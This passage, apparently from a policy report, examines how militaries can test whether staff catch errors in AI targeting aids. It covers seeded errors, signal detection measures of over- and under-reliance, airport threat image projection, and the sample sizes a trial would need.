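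### Challenge when time is short

*The Good Operation* expects officials to make decisions under pressure but still calls for them to build in challenge. How much challenge is possible depends on the decision. In March 2018, the British government called its processes "Chilcot compliant", according to The Tablet's *Did the May administration follow its own prescriptions*. A chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma followed days later. Britain joined strikes in response a week after the attack, which is long enough for a red team to examine the main evidence. SONAC has since run rapid exercises on subjects such as Ukraine.

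A warning that missiles are about to be launched may leave only minutes. Nobody can assemble a red team in that time, and checking the software's output by hand can use up the time that the software saved. Officials therefore have to decide beforehand how to challenge such a warning. They could agree that an AI warning may put forces on alert but cannot by itself justify a strike, and name the independent source that must confirm it. This rule takes little time to apply in a crisis. It would do serious harm if the warning were correct and the second source failed, so leaders would need to decide whether they are more willing to risk striking on a false warning or failing to act on a real one.

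Allies can provide a further check when they share intelligence. A partner that does not trust the software may ask for the original images before it joins an operation. The delay is helpful if the software has mislabeled the images, but it can be dangerous if the launchers it identified are real.

People can also create urgency. *The Good Operation* lists as a warning sign a timetable that politics or military planning has compressed more than events require. AI makes this easier, because an assessment that arrives in minutes can make a decision within the hour seem natural. A minister who asks what would be lost by waiting until tomorrow may give staff enough time to find any errors in the assessment.

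### No score for catching a wrong finding

The published accounts of these tools describe activity more than results. The Civil Service gives the number of SONAC's exercises but not how often they changed a decision or whether the change improved it. It concedes that challenge "is not always successful". The Turing Institute's exercise tested what information officials wanted from a classifier, but did not compare officials who received an expert briefing with those who didn't. Neither account reports a trial in which a team had to find a planted AI error.

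Red teams may help because they look for independent evidence, which operators of automated systems often neglect, and briefings may help because they can tell a leader about a known fault just before it matters. But Skitka's pairs of students followed as many wrong directives as students working alone, so adding a second person does not necessarily add a check. A red team that reads only the written assessment would be in much the same position as the minister, so it would need to see the images, the false-label rate and the number of lorries searched.

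## Measuring whether a programme works

Testing whether a red team, a retrained crew or an embedded specialist catches the software's mistakes requires planting mistakes and counting how many they miss. Airports have long planted test items in baggage screeners' work, so there is a precedent for testing staff on duty this way.

### Six measures, ranked

The table ranks six measures by how much each reveals about whether staff follow good advice and override bad advice.

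| Rank | Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour on seeded errors mixed with correct outputs | How often staff follow wrong advice and reject right advice | How they would handle a kind of error that nobody planted |
| 2 | Unaided tests | Whether staff can still do the task themselves | Whether they use that skill to check the software |
| 3 | Results in operations | Whether the unit makes fewer harmful mistakes in real work | Usually, whether training was the reason |
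| 4 | Knowledge tests | Whether staff know how the system fails | Whether they act on that knowledge when busy |
| 5 | Stated trust | What staff think of the software | Whether they rely on it at the right times |
| 6 | Attendance | Who took the course | Whether the course changed anything |

Commanders ultimately care about results in operations, but these are hard to interpret. If an analyst dismisses a real launcher, nobody may ever find out, whereas a strike on a crane mistaken for a launcher will probably come to light, so the record over-represents false alarms. The enemy, the software and the pace of work also change from year to year. Output figures, such as 20 people using Maven doing the work of 2,000, do not count errors.

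The first unaided test has to take place before staff start using the software, and the Navy's competency checks are a good model for it. The tests should include the kinds of cases the software gets wrong, because staff may have picked up its mistakes.

Trust questionnaires are cheap and popular. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found subjective ratings in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. But people may trust a system merely because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. Testing trainees' knowledge is not enough either, as Skitka's research with students showed.

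### The two rates that matter

Two error rates describe how well staff use an aid:

- **Wrong advice followed** is the number of wrong outputs that staff accept, divided by all the wrong outputs they receive.
- **Right advice rejected** is the number of right outputs that staff overrule, divided by all the right outputs they receive.

An evaluation needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a course can reduce one by increasing the other. Researchers often report only one. Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

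These rates do not show why a person agreed with the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. For example, an analyst who agrees with the aid that an object is a launcher may have recognised it herself. Many researchers therefore record people's answers before and after the advice, and look only at cases where the first answer differed from the advice. They measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the aid was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the aid was wrong.

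Asking staff for an answer before and after they see the software's label gives a clearer picture of their reasoning, but having to answer first changes the job. If staff normally see the label at once, the main test should show it at once too. A separate session that collects both answers can help explain the result.

### When less automation bias means more errors

Suppose an aid answers 1,000 questions of the form "launcher or not a launcher?" and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one. Staff take a course that warns them about automation bias, with these results:

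| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 10% of 900 = 90 | 20% of 900 = 180 |
| Wrong answers followed | 60% of 100 = 60 | 30% of 100 = 30 |
| Total errors | 150 | 210 |

The course has halved automation bias, and performance has worsened. An evaluator who counted only the wrong answers followed would call it a success.

Staff who accepted every answer would have made 100 errors, fewer than either figure in the table. An evaluation should therefore also report how well the aid does alone and how well staff do without it.

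Whether the course reduces total errors depends on how often the aid is wrong. With these rates, it would do so if the aid were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A force could therefore find that a course reduces errors in a region where the software performs badly but increases them where it works well.

### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates two changes that the totals combine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm.

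Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is zero if they follow both equally often. Response bias, written c, measures their general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality. A negative value means that they lean towards accepting it and a positive value that they lean towards rejecting it. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

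c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

Before the course, staff followed 90 per cent of the AI's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Sensitivity was 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and bias was −0.77. Afterwards, they followed 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37 and a bias of −0.16.

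The course therefore taught staff to tell good advice from bad, but it also made them more suspicious of all advice. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, the added suspicion caused more errors than the new skill prevented. If staff had stayed as ready to accept advice as before, the new skill would have cut the errors from 150 to about 120. The instructors should keep whatever taught staff to spot bad answers and drop the general warnings.

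Real data can show the opposite problem, under-reliance. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. More warnings would probably have made their decisions worse, since the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. The 34 and 80 per cent rates cover only disagreements, so they are not comparable with the rates in the invented example.

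An aid also gives advice when it raises no alarm. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calculates separate thresholds for acting after an alarm and after no alarm, because the chance that something is there differs between the two cases. Evaluators should likewise score responses to false labels separately from responses to missing ones. Practice with one type of error did not help Bahner's students with the other.

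### When one error costs more than the other

Comparing 150 errors with 210 treats all errors as equally serious. If following a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 90 + 60k before the course and 180 + 30k afterwards. These are equal when k is 3, so the course is worthwhile if following wrong advice is more than three times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

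The harm from following a mistaken aid depends on the mistake. If the aid has labelled a crane as a launcher, following it may lead to a strike on the crane. If it has labelled a real launcher as a crane, following it may let a missile hit a city. Evaluators therefore need to weight each kind of mistake separately. Commanders should set these weights before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose values that make the programme look good.

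### Planted images in airport screening

Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something and learns immediately whether the image was planted. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the method's basic principles to remarks Broadbent published in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

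In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past screeners in their bags.

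Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. But screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. A planted-error score can therefore help to compare people or track changes, but it may exaggerate how many real errors people would catch.

The study also gives an idea of how many planted items a fair score requires. Reliability runs from 0, when scores are pure chance, to 1, when they reflect only real differences between people. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect of a longer test, where k is how many times longer it is:

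new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which would require about 159 images. By the last half-year, it required 324, because scores had risen so high that they no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

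An analyst who handled 50 outputs a shift, one of them containing a deliberately seeded error, would need more than 150 shifts to see 159 such errors. The number of errors would differ for her work, but it suggests that most headquarters should use seeded errors to judge courses and units, not to punish individuals.

The system at this airport also recorded too little about false alarms to calculate screeners' sensitivity and bias, so a screener who suspected every bag would have had a perfect score. Planting complete images of bags, some with threats and some without, would solve this. A military version should likewise include AI outputs that the examiners know are correct.

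A screener looks for a threat, whereas an analyst also has to judge the software's advice. The Federal Aviation Administration evaluated threat image projection in a setting closer to the analyst's, on a checked-baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically.

### Designing a trial

The training of staff and the testing of software usually happen separately. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on testing AI systems during development. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that defence testing has focused on the technical product and not on how it fits with its operators. A trial of a training programme has to test both together:

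1. Test every crew before training, with and without the software.
2. Assign whole crews to the course by lottery. If the analyst takes the course and the colleague beside her does not, she will probably pass on what she learns.
3. Give the other crews the same number of hours of ordinary practice. Otherwise any improvement could come from the extra time at the task.
4. Test both groups in full shifts at a normal workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high, so a short, quiet test could miss the problem.
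5. Seed errors at a low rate, such as one output in 50, and include both false labels and missing ones. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, so a test full of errors would flatter them.
6. Repeat the test after three months, after a year and after a software update, using errors that the new version makes.

Evaluators should count every crew in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if some members skipped the course. Otherwise the trained group could look better only because its less motivated members had dropped out.

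Testing staff with seeded errors can also train them, because anyone told straight away that they followed one has received the failure-exposure training described earlier. Both groups should therefore see the same seeded errors during the test and get their results only at the end.

Hawley and colleagues say that people have positive control of a weapon only if they consciously reason through the decision to fire. A crew can reject an error planted as a test by luck, so examiners should ask crews to explain a sample of their decisions.

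The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes measuring people and machines before, during and after a simulated disturbance, a method it calls promising but still in need of validation. A software update is one disturbance that a force can plan for. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, urge the department to test systems throughout their lives instead of once. Training also needs continual assessment, since an update can make last year's score meaningless.

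Some crews could try a new procedure instead of a course. Berger and colleagues propose one in which a person and the AI answer independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides if they disagree. They tested it by combining answers that people had already given. In all ten datasets it was more accurate than the usual method of showing people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than the usual method, so it would suit a targeting cell only if the overall gain outweighed those errors. It also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

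### How many people a trial needs

In the West Point comparison, the adjusted rates of following wrong advice were about 18 per cent for young civilians and 8 per cent for cadets. Suppose an army hopes that a course will produce a fall of this size. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect that does not exist. The number of independent wrong-advice trials needed in each group is:

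n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.18 and p₂ at 0.08, n is about 174. A trial here means one occasion on which somebody receives wrong advice.

If each person receives wrong advice five times, the army needs more than 174 trials per group, because a person who is careless once is likely to be careless again. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, it has to multiply 174 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. That makes 313 trials, or about 63 people, per group.

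Even 63 is too few if members of a crew tend to make similar decisions. With four-member crews and a correlation of 0.05 between crewmates' decisions, the multiplier rises by 5 × 3 × 0.05, from 1.8 to 2.55. The effect of the course may also be smaller than the gap between civilians and cadets.

| Expected fall in wrong advice followed | Assumption about crews | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
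| From 18% to 8% | Crewmates no more alike than strangers | About 63 |
| From 18% to 8% | Crews of four, with a correlation of 0.05 | About 92, in 23 crews |
| From 18% to 13% | Crewmates no more alike than strangers | About 295 |

These numbers are feasible for a large army but not for a single headquarters. Several units would have to use the same software and test and pool their results.

It is harder to detect whether staff have begun to reject more correct advice. Suppose the aid is wrong in 2 per cent of outputs, so that 1,000 outputs contain 20 wrong answers and 980 right ones. If the share of wrong answers that staff accept falls from 18 to 8 per cent, two errors are prevented. But if staff also reject two more of the right answers, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points, the gain disappears unless those errors matter less than the ones prevented. No trial of this size could detect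 such a small change. Commanders should decide in advance how large an increase they would accept and make the trial big enough to rule out anything larger.

### What a perfect score proves

A crew that catches all 60 errors in its annual test could still have a true miss rate of about 5 per cent. A crew with that miss rate would get a perfect score about once in 22 tests (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

If a crew catches every planted error in a test, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives an approximate upper limit on its true miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For a crew that misses none of 60, the limit is 3 ÷ 60, or 5 per cent. To show that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the crew would have to catch about 300 in a row. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, that means checking about 15,000 outputs.

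The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and resemble those the crew will meet in service. Testing the crew on sixty versions of the crane on the lorry would show only that they recognise that crane.

### Measuring specialists and embedded experts

Specialists may improve a unit's results without changing what any operator can do, so they need additional measures.

Counting the faults specialists find rewards those who report trivial ones or work with bad software. A better test is to plant several faults in a copy of the system and see what share they find. To estimate how many real faults remain, an independent tester can examine the same software as the specialist. If the specialist finds 12 faults, the tester finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. They have found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 probably remain. The true number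 may be higher, because both are likely to find the easy ones.

Evaluators should measure time to correction from when the software first makes the error, not from when somebody reports it. Otherwise a specialist who takes three months to notice a fault and a day to correct it would score well. Evaluators should also record when the specialist warned the operators, because a temporary rule, such as one about lorries at farms, can protect them while developers work on a permanent correction. They must keep uncorrected faults in the figures.

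Evaluators can check whether the AI recommendations that staff overturn were actually wrong. If a specialist overturns 30 recommendations and 20 of them were wrong, she has prevented 20 errors and caused 10. An evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the recommendations she let stand, since somebody who overturns only the most obvious mistakes will have a perfect record of correct overturns.

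**Performance when the specialist is absent.** The unit should choose the specialist's days away by lottery and seed errors at the same rate throughout. In an invented example, a crew catches 75 per cent of seeded errors before the specialist arrives. Afterwards, it catches 90 per cent when the specialist is present but only 60 per cent on other shifts, because the analysts have stopped checking for themselves. If the specialist covers one shift in three, the crew catches 70 per cent overall, which is worse than before the appointment. A test held only while the specialist was present would have shown a large improvement.

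### Gaming, recognisable tests and secrecy

Once a score affects careers, people find ways to raise it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results on planted images. An analyst who knew that only missed errors counted against her could reject every doubtful output. Also counting the correct outputs she rejects removes that incentive. Commanders have an interest in good results and could tell a unit when the test was coming, so an outside office should choose the dates and keep the test items.

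The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) covers several of these dangers at airports. It forbids any sign that a planted image is coming, allows only authorised people to manage the system, and requires the system to store each screener's results for at least a year. If an airport plants pictures of whole bags, its library must be large enough that a screener should not see the same picture again within 12 months.

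Staff may still recognise a test. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. A force can reduce the problem by replaying real errors from its own software instead of inventing new ones. It can also show experienced operators a mixture of seeded and genuine errors and ask which are which. If they do better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

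When tests are realistic, an analyst may dismiss a strange but genuine output as another test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which a screener is told that an image was not planted and wrongly assumes that the bag is safe. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat every output as real until the system identifies it as a test.

A false target planted in a live targeting system could reach somebody who acts on it. The software would have to stop the item as soon as the analyst responded, and that safeguard could fail. For decisions about the use of force, replaying old data on a separate system is safer, even though staff will know it is an exercise. Planting false items in a live system suits work in which a mistake does little harm, such as an early stage of sorting images.

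Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret. An enemy who learned that analysts accept false labels on farm vehicles could disguise launchers as tractors. But officials can also use secrecy to hide a programme's failure. A force could keep the images and the types of fault secret and publish the trial's design, the number of participants, both error rates and how long any improvement lasted. Before the trial starts, it should give an outside auditor the design and a record of how heavily it will weigh each type of error, so that nobody can later omit an error rate that got worse. If even the error rates are too sensitive to publish, auditors with security clearance could check them and say publicly whether the programme met the standard.
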